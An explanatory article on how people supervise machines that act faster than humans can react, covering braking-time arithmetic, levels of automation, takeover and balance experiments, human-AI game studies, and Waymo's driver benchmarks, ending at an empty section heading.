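# Working with autonomous systems that act too fast for human supervision

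## Why some machines act before a person can decide

Some machines have to act within seconds or fractions of a second, before a person could grasp what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Automatic emergency brakes on cars are a familiar example. Some fighter jets pull themselves out of a dive, some exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears) push back against a stumble, some factory robots work within arm's length of people, and some drones steer themselves through the last seconds of flight. People still design these machines, switch them on, ride in them and stand next to them, and engineers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about what part those people should play while the machine is acting.

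A car shows the difficulty in numbers. It travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when an obstacle appears 60 m ahead, so it will get there in 2.0 s. Those two seconds are the time budget, the time between the first sign that action is needed and the moment when action comes too late. Suppose that hard braking takes 8 m/s off the speed every second. Whoever brakes after a delay of *t* seconds has already used up 30*t* metres of road, and the speed at impact depends on what remains:

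$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{30^2 - 2 \times 8 \times (60 - 30t)}$$

| Who brakes | Delay | Road used before braking | Speed at impact | Share of the car's original energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.2 s | 6 m | 6 m/s | 4% |
| Attentive driver | 1.0 s | 30 m | 20.5 m/s | 47% |
| Driver who must first take over | 2.7 s | 81 m, past the obstacle | 30 m/s | 100% |

The last driver has been letting the car drive itself and needs 2.7 s to take over control from it, so their foot reaches the brake 0.7 s after the crash.

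A car at 30 m/s needs 56.25 m to stop, so braking prevents the collision only if it starts within 0.125 s. Braking that starts later can only make the impact less severe. In *REACT* (2025), a prototype that warns drivers of collisions responded in 35 to 50 milliseconds on average, but that covers only the computing, and brakes need more time to build up pressure. A total of 0.2 s is fast but realistic, so even the machine would hit the obstacle. These calculations also assume that the obstacle is really there.

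### Supervisory control

Most thinking about people and automatic machines starts from supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, by Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who helped develop the idea, traces it to machines operated from a distance. Around 1945 Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle the radioactive material inside. Similar arms later went onto submarines and took over work from divers in the offshore oil industry.

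Control by hand worked poorly over longer distances. A radio signal takes about 1.3 s each way between Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of every movement more than two and a half seconds late. Operators coped by moving a little, then stopping to wait for the picture. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) proposed a remote machine that would make limited decisions on its own while a person on Earth supervised it. McCandlish (1967) tested the idea at MIT with a simulated manipulator in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*.

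These jobs could wait for the operator. In one early laboratory version, the operator taught a robot arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, then started the routine with a single button. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing "stop". The nut stayed on its bolt while the operator worked out what had gone wrong, and taking half a minute to do so only delayed the job. Many industrial plants can also tolerate such delays.

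Speed was part of the idea from the beginning. Sheridan notes that supervisory control had advantages even without a signal delay, because a robot arm that must not drop things or bump into them needs quicker reactions than a distant operator can supply. The machine handled these fast reactions and left the slower work to the person. This arrangement causes trouble when the person also has to act quickly to intervene.

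Machines that act before a person can decide are now part of ordinary life. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) reviews fifty years of one research journal and finds automation spreading to settings where time is short or mistakes are dangerous, to machines that move around the physical world, and to people with no professional training. The papers were sorted by title and abstract, so this is a rough guide, but the automated car plainly belongs to all three trends. Robotics researchers discussed the problem that same year at a conference workshop titled *Human-Robot Teaming Beyond Human Operational Speeds*.

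### Levels of automation and the veto

In 1978 Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank described ten levels of dividing work between a person and a computer, which later researchers reworded and refined. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 the computer acts first and tells the person less and less about it, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken these descriptions more seriously than expected.

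*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind. At level 5, the machine does nothing until a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, so it goes ahead if that person is distracted or merely slow.

When a car has only 2.0 s to respond to an obstacle, a veto window long enough for the driver to use leaves too little time to brake effectively. If the system announces that it will brake and gives the driver one second to object, braking starts at 1.2 s and the car hits the obstacle at 22.7 m/s, which is faster than when the attentive driver brakes alone. A half-second window lowers the impact speed to 16.6 m/s, but half a second is hardly enough to find out why the car is about to brake.

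Designers can avoid this problem by having the car brake immediately and letting the driver cancel. Cancelling is an override, a person's action that stops or overpowers the machine's. This approach works for brakes because a fraction of a second of mistaken braking usually does little harm, but it would not work for a warhead.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation use three phrases more often than the ten levels. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, relate each phrase to the time available. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for the person's approval before acting, which suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts independently while the person receives updates and gives guidance. Hobbs and Li recommend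 this where human decisions may come too slowly. With the human *out of* the loop, the machine observes and acts with at most some initial guidance, for instance where regular communication is impossible.

In the middle arrangement, the person watching can correct the machine only if there is time left after seeing what it does. Baum and Laux conclude that in emergency braking, for example, the driver is not meaningfully on the loop in real time, because the braking is over too soon. The driver may still be able to adjust the system's sensitivity, or the distance at which it triggers, before setting off. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, provided that the person can look at how the system behaved and revise the settings. This is very different from the usual picture of someone watching a screen, so it helps to ask which of the two the phrase "human on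 the loop" refers to.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop metaphor for most purposes. "Keep me in the loop" is a request for information, whereas a control loop sends instructions back to the machine, and using "loop" for both hides the difference. They mainly criticize how the term is applied to software that makes decisions about people, and they accept that a robot with a remote supervisor contains a real loop. But the same confusion arises with fast machines. A driver who sees a warning light 0.3 s before impact is in the loop in the sense of being informed, but has no control. "Out of the loop" is also ambiguous, since psychologists often use it for an operator who is formally in charge but has lost track of the situation.

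In automatic protection, a machine monitors a person. It stays passive until harm is imminent, acts without asking for approval, and then hands control back. Hobbs and Li describe one example, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter. While the pilot flies, software compares the aircraft's path with the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

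### The ironies of automation

Monitoring an automated system suits people poorly, even when they have time to correct it. The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers process plants and flight decks. It describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and the hardest of these is rescuing the system when the automation fails.

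Automation weakens the skills an operator needs to take over. A practised operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has only monitored it for months may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because it usually happens when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

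Monitoring also fails because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, as experiments on vigilance have shown. Alarms can take over this task, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms are broken. Operators also have no way to check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because plants install computers to decide faster, and on more information, than a person can. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an "impossible task". Designers could make the computer decide at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, but they would lose some of the performance they installed it for. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), published more than forty years after *Ironies of Automation*, describes the same trade-off in present-day AI as a dilemma between effective supervision and performance.

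Bainbridge argued from knowledge of control rooms and other people's experiments, and ran no test of her own. The operators she described had minutes to respond, while a driver has two seconds. That is too short to diagnose anything, so her points about diagnosis matter less for driving and her point about speed matters more.

### Where the seconds go

To respond to an event, a person has to notice it, understand it, choose an action and move. *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2022) gives typical times for a pilot on course to collide with another aircraft. The pilot takes 0.1 s to see the object, 1.0 s to recognise it as an aircraft, 5.0 s to realise that the two paths will cross, 4.0 s to decide which way to turn and 0.4 s to move their muscles. The aircraft then takes 2.0 s to respond, which makes 12.5 s in total. These are old US Navy figures,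 and they don't show how much pilots vary. Understanding and choosing take 9 of the 12.5 s. A driver with an obstacle straight ahead has far less to work out, which is why the time in the car example is only 1.0 s.

Better displays mainly help people notice danger sooner, which gives them more time to respond but doesn't make them respond faster. According to the FAA, accident investigators found that a traffic warning system would have given 30 to 39 seconds' notice before a 2019 mid-air collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, well over the 12.5 seconds needed. Looking at a display also takes time, since eyes need 1 to 2 seconds to refocus from an instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away. Displays help little when there is no earlier sign of danger to show, as with the obstacle that appears at 60 m.

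Training mainly shortens the time an operator takes to choose a response, and the movement itself was never the main delay. Bainbridge thought that operators could gain time by practising responses until they no longer need thought, but only if they rehearse often on a realistic simulator and the designers have foreseen every type of failure. In an unforeseen failure, the operator has to work out what to do. Understanding the situation is harder to speed up, because it depends on knowing what was going on beforehand. Operators running a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, and someone called back to the controls in an emergency doesn't have that time. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the remedies of training, procedures and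 design.

It can also be unclear when to start timing a driver's response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in real traffic, evidence that something is wrong often builds up gradually, as when a car ahead drifts, slows a little, and drifts again. The paper proposes starting the clock when the evidence first becomes surprising, so the measured time budget depends partly on what the driver had reason to expect.

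Bainbridge argued that designers should not rely on people to respond to failures that unfold within a few seconds and give no warning. A system that can fail this way needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### Three people, four views

The person a fast machine affects is not always the one who could control it. An operator starts the machine, sets it up and may be able to override it. The machine may carry or move someone else, such as a passenger in a car or a patient using a powered walking frame. A driver is in both positions, operating the car and being carried by it. A bystander, such as a pedestrian or a visitor on a factory floor, never agreed to use the machine. Wilson and colleagues observe that people on the receiving end of a system's decisions rarely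 count as "in the loop", however much they have at stake.

A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention when none was needed, such as a car braking at 8 m/s² for a shadow on the road. The car's driver is startled but can press the accelerator, while a passenger can only hold on. A second driver is following 20 m behind, with both cars travelling at 30 m/s. That driver takes 1.0 s to react, brakes just as hard, and still hits the first car three seconds after it began braking, at a closing speed of 8 m/s. The second driver had no say in the braking system's settings.

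There are four competing views on the person's role. The first is that a person must always be able to step in. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats this as a design requirement, and defines an intervention as something that works only within a certain time slot. The second is that the machine should act alone in the last seconds, because a slower person can only delay or spoil what it does. The third is that the two should share control, doing the same task at the same time and both influencing the outcome, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. The fourth is that people should decide beforehand by setting the machine's operating limits (the places, times, speeds and conditions within which it may act) and answer for those limits afterwards.

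## How researchers study people and fast machines

The four views differ partly on facts, such as how quickly a distracted driver can brake, or whether a sudden push from an exoskeleton steadies its wearer. To find out, researchers either stage emergencies that last a few seconds or search for recordings of real ones. Staged emergencies lack the danger and much of the surprise of real ones, but researchers can't rerun a recorded emergency with a different machine, except in simulation.

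### Takeover experiments

In the usual takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself. The experimenter assigns another task, such as watching a video or making a phone call. After a while the car meets something it cannot handle, for example a broken-down vehicle in its lane, and a sound, light or vibration signals the volunteer to take over. The volunteer then has a fixed time budget to brake or steer. Test-track experiments use a real car and a soft dummy as the obstacle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, classes a budget of 8 s or less as high urgency. Such a budget can still be four times what the driver had in the earlier car example.

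The main measure is takeover time, which the international standard ISO 21959 defines as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers count manual driving as starting when the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button that switches to manual. Others count it from the first deliberate input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel.

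Liang and colleagues have good reason to prefer the second reading. Earlier experiments found that drivers take about the same time to put their hands on the wheel in different situations, perhaps because reaching for it is close to a reflex. Researchers who timed only the hands could wrongly conclude that a confusing situation has no effect on the driver.

The thresholds used to measure takeover time have faults. A sleeve that catches the steering wheel can turn it by 2 degrees, which can count as a takeover. A driver who looks up, sees a clear lane and rightly leaves the controls alone has no recorded takeover time. A wild swerve and a well-judged lane change can both begin 1.5 s after the request to take over, so researchers also record whether the car crashed, how close it came to crashing, how hard it braked and how sharply it turned.

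Averages can mislead too, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers out of ten need 2 s and the tenth needs 8 s, the mean is 2.6 s. A budget of 3 s exceeds that mean but is too short for one driver in ten.

Surprise is the hardest thing to preserve in these experiments. After one takeover a volunteer expects the next, so only the first is a true surprise. A team that puts 40 people through ten takeovers each collects 400 measurements but only 40 surprises, or 20 per group if it is comparing two warning sounds. The other 360 measurements are useful for studying how people learn. Even the first takeover is less surprising than a real one, because the volunteers know they are in an experiment about self-driving cars. In a simulator they also know that nobody can get hurt, which may be one reason takeover times differ between simulators and real cars.

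The protocol also has the first view built into it, because the person is always asked to take control. To find out whether the driver's intervention helped, a team has to add a condition in which the car keeps control and brakes by itself, then compare crashes across conditions.

### Pushing people off balance

For an exoskeleton or a powered walking frame, the emergency is a fall, which researchers can cause directly. A volunteer stands on a platform or treadmill belt that jerks without warning, moving the feet while the rest of the body stays behind. A ceiling harness catches anyone who falls. Electrodes on the skin record muscle activity, sensors under the feet record how the person's weight shifts, and cameras track markers on the limbs.

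Muscle recordings show which responses came too early to be deliberate. When the platform under a person moves, muscles around the ankle respond after roughly a tenth of a second, well before the person could choose to act. A team testing an exoskeleton can therefore check whether the motor pushed before the wearer's reflexes, along with them, or so late that it worked against a recovery already under way.

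To measure balance, researchers need the body's speed as well as its position. A person can have their weight well inside their feet and still be certain to topple because they are moving too fast. A common measure, the margin of stability, treats the body as an upside-down pendulum:

$$\text{margin} = b - \left(x + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/l}}\right)$$

Here *b* is the position of the toes, *x* the position of the body's centre of mass, *v* its forward speed, *g* the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *l* the length of the pendulum, about the length of a leg. If someone with *l* = 1.0 m has their centre of mass 0.10 m behind the toes and moving forward at 0.5 m/s, the speed term is 0.16 m and the margin is −0.06 m. Pressing the toes down will no longer stop the fall, so the person has to step, swing their arms, grab something or get a push from the machine.

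People in balance experiments get used to being jerked even faster than drivers get used to takeover requests. The first jerk typically provokes a bigger and clumsier response than later ones, and volunteers who expect another stiffen up. Experimenters vary the direction and timing and mix in trials where nothing moves, so volunteers can't predict when the next jerk will come, but they still know to expect one. The volunteers are often young and healthy, while many of the devices are meant for older people in poor health. Losing one's balance on a moving floor is also unusual, and tripping on the edge of a rug may call for a different response.

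### Hidden operators

When a machine does not exist yet, or works too poorly to put near volunteers, researchers can have a hidden person play its part. This is called a Wizard-of-Oz study, after the film in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a curtain. In one version for cars, a volunteer sits in what looks like the driver's seat of an automated vehicle while a second driver, hidden behind a partition, steers with another set of controls. To study pedestrians, researchers have hidden the driver inside a costume that looks like an empty car seat.

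The method shows how people behave on real roads around a machine they believe is real, years before anyone can build it. But the wizard reacts no faster than any other driver, so cannot imitate an automatic brake unless the event is scripted. If the wizard knows that a dummy will roll into the road at a given post, the car can start braking at any moment the experimenter chooses. Because every fast event must be scripted, researchers cannot use the method to study what happens when a machine reacts quickly to something nobody foresaw.

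Wizards, the hidden human drivers, also tend to drive better than the machine they stand in for, or at least to make human mistakes instead of a machine's. A volunteer who trusts a careful wizard might therefore not trust a system that brakes for shadows. At the end, researchers usually ask whether the volunteer suspected anything, then explain the deception.

### Games with a running clock

Researchers can use cooperative video games to study people and artificial agents working at the same time, cheaply and with hundreds of participants. The most popular is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They carry onions to pots, wait for the soup and deliver it for a joint score. Both cooks move at once, so each has to guess where the other is heading.

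The largest recent study discussed here that tested this task with human players is Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of AI cooks in many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent alongside those cooks to prepare it for unfamiliar partners and rooms. The team recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 online. After a practice round, each person played in one of two kitchens, with one game of 200 time steps with each of six AI partners, in random order. The new agent had the highest average score with human partners in both kitchens, although it had trained in neither and four of its five rivals had trained in them. Players also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way than its rivals.

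One short game per partner gives researchers little more than a first impression. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents a platform for running such experiments, people played repeatedly with an AI cook and delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves. The team's score stayed flat, so scores alone would not have revealed the change. Tests without people can also make an agent look better than it is with human partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second games, and the human-AI teams generally scored lower than teams of AI agents alone, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience.

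Games also let researchers vary how much the machine decides for itself, which is awkward to do with a real car. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) replaced the kitchen with an office. A person and a robot on opposite sides of a counter sorted deliveries, and some jobs needed both of them because only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels. The person could not see behind their avatar, so they might miss the doorbell and lose a delivery. Across 50 participants, teams did best when the robot changed its level of autonomy with the situation rather than keeping to one level throughout.

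When reading such studies, it helps to check whether the game keeps running while the player thinks. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a game of 2,400 steps lasted four minutes, or ten steps per second. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study with 30 participants, a game lasted three to six minutes "depending on human decision time", which suggests that it at least sometimes paused while people thought. Such a game can show whether partners understand each other, but not whether they can do so fast enough.

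*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on a bomb-disposal game in which one player sees the bomb and the other has the manual, with models in both roles. In one mode the countdown keeps running while a model composes its reply, and in the other it pauses and each action uses a fixed 3 s. Nine out of ten pairs of human players defused an entry-level bomb in real time, but models from five families never did. The models also struggled on a one-puzzle bomb with unlimited time to think, so slowness explains only part of their failure.

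*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses slowness by splitting the agent into two language models. A small one picks the next action in the kitchen, while a larger one works out in the background what the partner is trying to do. In one experiment the human player followed a fixed strategy, so its scores are weak evidence of how the agent copes with people who act as they please.

In kitchen games, nobody gets hurt or feels a force, and players know the rules from the start. A more serious limitation for this subject is that the AI cook usually gets one move per time step, like the person, which removes the speed difference that makes an automatic brake or dive-recovery system hard to work with. The games are good evidence on how partners anticipate each other and stay out of each other's way, but poor evidence on what a person can do in the last second before a crash.

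### Near-crashes and the always-attentive driver

Researchers can study recordings of real emergencies. In a large American study called SHRP2, more than 3,000 volunteers drove for two years in cars fitted with cameras and radar. Such recordings show what a driver did, but arguments about fast machines usually depend on what a different driver would have done in the same situation. Researchers estimate this with counterfactual simulation, in which they rebuild the event on a computer and replace the original driver's response with a model's.

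Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used the method to check two driver models from UN Regulation 157, the rules for cars that keep their own lane on motorways. The regulation requires these cars to do at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, whom the models represent. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car had cut in abruptly. They reconstructed both cars' paths from the video and found the moment when the real driver's braking reached 0.2 m/s². From then on, they kept that driver's car at constant speed until the model triggered braking.

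The first model registers a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s before it can brake, and it brakes only if a collision is less than 2 s away. It generally reacted later than the real drivers in the recordings and crashed in three of the 38 events, so an automated car could beat it and still drive worse than those people did. The second model matches its braking to the threat. It started braking much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

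The choice of events puts the models at a disadvantage, though. All 38 were near-crashes, so the human drivers had avoided a crash every time. The selection also excluded events with distracted drivers, as well as those in which the driver steered, since the models can only brake.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with a stricter model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe it as a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger, and concede that no real population drives like that, since everybody looks away sometimes. The model's response time is a straight line:

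$$T_{\text{response}} = a + b \times T_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The ramp-up time is the time from the first sign of the surprising event to its end. A child who darts out produces a short ramp-up and a fast response, and a car that drifts slowly out of its lane produces a slower one. Waymo estimates the line relating response time to ramp-up time from recordings of drivers who were watching the road, then adjusts *a* to make the test harder or easier. It uses a smaller value when the other party is a pedestrian or a cyclist. After the response time has passed, the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever ends best, though a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

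When Waymo replaced the driver who had to respond in reconstructed fatal crashes with this model, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%, which makes the model a demanding benchmark. It is also Waymo's own benchmark, and the company controls one of its settings. Kusano and colleagues say that applying the model to some situations takes expert judgment.

Research from outside the company supports the idea that response time grows with the build-up of evidence. Researchers model signs of danger as adding up in the driver's mind until the total reaches a limit and the driver acts. One such sign is looming, the rate at which the car ahead expands in the driver's view. For a car of width *W* at distance *d*, with a closing speed of *v*, that rate is about *Wv/d²*. For a car 1.8 m wide and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is 0.007 radians per second at 50 m and 0.029 at 25 m, four times as much. Because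 the evidence grows so unevenly, no single reaction time fits every case. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of 28 such modelling studies, reports that in several of them these models matched the timing of people's braking better than fixed thresholds did. However, one hand-tuned version braked later than real drivers did in near-crashes.

A collision in January 2026 showed how much a simulation's result depends on where it starts. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car without passengers struck a 9-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under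 6 mph before contact. By the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The Waymo car had at most 12% of its initial kinetic energy left at impact, compared with 68% for the modelled human's car.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, objects to the starting point, arguing in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have responded to the school, the hour and the other children before anyone stepped out. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports the same argument and says that the engineer Missy Cummings called on Waymo to publish the video.

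The company's own figures allow a rough check. Its modelled human driver brakes from 17 to 14 mph before hitting the child. An equally attentive driver who was already down to 10 mph when the child appeared at the same distance would have had at least as much road to brake in, and would have hit the child at under 3 mph. That is slower than the modelled human and possibly slower than the automated car. Comparing the car with a driver who starts at the same speed measures only the car's reflexes, so Koopman is right that the comparison leaves out whether that speed was appropriate.

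Waymo has also used simulation to find out what a car would have done if a person had not stepped in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company replayed moments when a test driver took control, this time leaving the software in charge. Other road users in the replay can't repeat their recorded movements, because they were reacting to a car that now behaves differently. The simulation uses a model of human collision avoidance to generate their responses, so the results depend partly on how accurate that model is.

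### Trust, workload and the sense of agency

Even when a machine handles an emergency well and no one is hurt, people may stop trusting it or feel that they are no longer the ones acting. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that the field grew out of older questions about trust, especially whether people trust a system as much as it deserves.

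Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire after the task. For workload they commonly use NASA-TLX, which has six scales covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gave its players that form after every game, along with questions about trust and how smoothly the team had worked. Questionnaires are easy to give and compare, but people answer them after they know the outcome. A driver whose car has just stopped short of a wall will probably rate it well, however the stop felt at the time. Behavior, such as how long people look away from the road or how often they override the machine, is a useful check on their answers.

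Researchers also use a more indirect test of sense of agency, a person's feeling that an action and its effects are their own. The test relies on intentional binding, in which people judge the gap between a deliberate act and its effect as shorter than it was. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras demonstrated this in 2002. Volunteers watched a fast-moving clock hand, pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. On average, they placed the key press 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier than in trials with only one of the two, which shortened the perceived gap to about 189 ms. When the experimenters instead made the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the perceived gap grew.

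The test avoids asking people "did you do that?", a question they tend to answer politely. But later work has weakened the link with agency. Some experiments found a similar shortening of the gap when people had not acted but believed that one event caused the other. A shorter gap may therefore reflect a sense of cause and effect more than a sense of ownership, and careful studies also ask people directly.

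Fast machines also make the test harder to use, because it requires the person to act before the effect occurs. An exoskeleton that pushes before its wearer has moved doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a car that brakes while the driver is looking at a phone. The test suits machines that amplify or complete a movement the person has begun, so it is more useful for studying shared control than automatic protection.

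### Rare, dangerous and hard to repeat

All these methods struggle with the same fact, that the events that matter hardly ever happen. Olleja and colleagues started from 685 dangerous cut-ins in SHRP2, and only three were crashes. Driving until enough crashes occur is no answer either. US roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. If an automated fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *m* miles without a death would be

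$$P = e^{-m/100{,}000{,}000}$$

and this falls to 5% only at about 300 million miles. A company would need that many miles without a single death to be 95% confident that its fleet is safer than the average, and a major change to the software would put the earlier miles in doubt.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that simulates collisions in which the drivers' reaction times, braking force and points of impact resemble those in real crash records. Engineers can use it to generate as many crashes as they want of the kinds already recorded, but it is less useful for studying kinds of crash that only automated cars will have.

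Danger also limits how researchers can test these systems. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap" in which operators don't trust a system because it has had too little testing, and won't allow more testing because they don't trust it. For spacecraft, they propose increasingly realistic tests, from simulation to the real flight computer, then real sensors and motors, and finally orbit. This works well for the machine, because a trained controller normally gives the same response to the same input. It can also go through one emergency thousands of times without coming to expect it, whereas a person can go through it unprepared only once.

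## View one: a person must always be able to step in

People who hold this view start from the fact that machines fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air-power centre, call such automation "brittle" because it "breaks suddenly and without warning". Their example is an unmanned boat that has to hold its position. The software adds engine power when a strong current pushes the boat, and also when seaweed fouls the propeller. The boat stays in place, so nobody notices a problem until the engine reaches full power. A supervisor who had seen the power climbing could have looked for the cause hours earlier. Cowen and Williams want automation to degrade gracefully, by reporting when it is compensating for something, reducing its own role in stages and leaving people able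 to take control again.

The view also rests on a moral argument, made in *Human-controllable AI*, that people must keep final authority over choices that affect life and safety because otherwise nobody can answer for the result. The paper would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks, propose decisions under supervision on moderate-risk ones, and play only a supporting role in high-risk ones such as surgery. This scheme sorts tasks by risk and ignores how long they take. Emergency braking is a matter of life and death, but it is over before anyone could approve it. Cowen and Williams want operators to consent to a machine's actions, except in cases like this, when almost no time remains.

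People who hold this view reply that designers can often prevent the shortage of time. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, say that human control depends on when decisions arise and how long people have to make them, so planners should set the moments for intervention in advance. Their guidelines draw on earlier research and two expert workshops and have not been tested in an experiment. Designers can make time by warning people earlier, having the machine announce an action and wait, slowing the machine down, or adjusting the time allowed to suit the person.

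### Warning earlier

In a two-stage warning, the first signal tells the driver to put the phone away and look up, and the second tells them to take the wheel. By the second signal, the driver should already know what the road ahead looks like. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers did best with 7 s between the signals. With 9 s, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

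A car travelling at 100 km/h must give its first warning 389 m before an obstacle to give the driver 14 s of notice. It can do that for a motorway exit or roadworks marked on its map, but not for another car that suddenly cuts in.

The machine also has to detect that it needs help, and it often misses the unforeseen failures that motivate this view. Software that mistakes the side of a white lorry for bright sky will not send a takeover request. Staged warnings therefore work for limits the designers knew about. For other failures, either a person has to keep watching, which people do badly, or a separate device has to check the machine.

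### Announcing an action and waiting

A veto window gives a person a set time to object before the machine acts. A designer sets its length by working backwards from the deadline. If a tank will overflow in 60 s and its valve takes 20 s to close, the window can last up to 40 s, which is long enough for an operator to check a gauge.

Baum and Laux count a review as real-time oversight whenever it can still change the outcome, even if it happens hours after the machine's decision. So a veto can work well when a fast computer runs a slow process.

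The weakness of a veto is that the system acts unless the operator objects. An operator who checks an action and rightly lets it pass leaves the same record as one who has fallen asleep. Air-defence crews with a veto have still let their batteries fire on friendly aircraft. A designer can instead make the system act only if the operator approves, but then a distracted operator blocks actions that were needed. The better default depends on which mistake does more harm.

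Waiting is also less disruptive if only part of the work has to stop. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which covers software agents that carry out long chains of tasks, proposes that the software trace which steps depend on the action under review and carry on with the others. Otherwise the reviewer becomes a bottleneck, and the organisation is tempted to cut back on reviewing. Tracing steps this way doesn't help with a braking car, which has no other steps to continue during a review.

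### Slowing down while waiting

A car can stretch its time budget by slowing down. If the obstacle is *T* seconds ahead at speed *v*, the car has *vT* metres in which to stop. Steady braking at a rate *a* takes *v*²/2*a* metres, so the car can stop without any help from the driver if

$$a \ge \frac{v}{2T}$$

If a car travelling at 100 km/h issues a takeover request 7 s before it would reach an obstacle, and immediately starts braking at 2.0 m/s², about a quarter of hard braking, it will stop just short of the obstacle. The driver can then take as long as they like. Braking at 1 m/s² would give the driver only 8.2 s.

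Under the formula, a car travelling at 30 m/s with an obstacle 2.0 s ahead must brake at 7.5 m/s², which is nearly its maximum. The braking that was meant to give the driver time to step in is then an emergency stop, which the machine has begun before the driver acts.

Slowing a machine down also works only if it has a safe state to move to. A robot arm can usually freeze where it is. A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, an aeroplane cannot stop in flight, and an exoskeleton that locks its joints while its wearer is stumbling may make them fall.

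### Fitting the time to the driver

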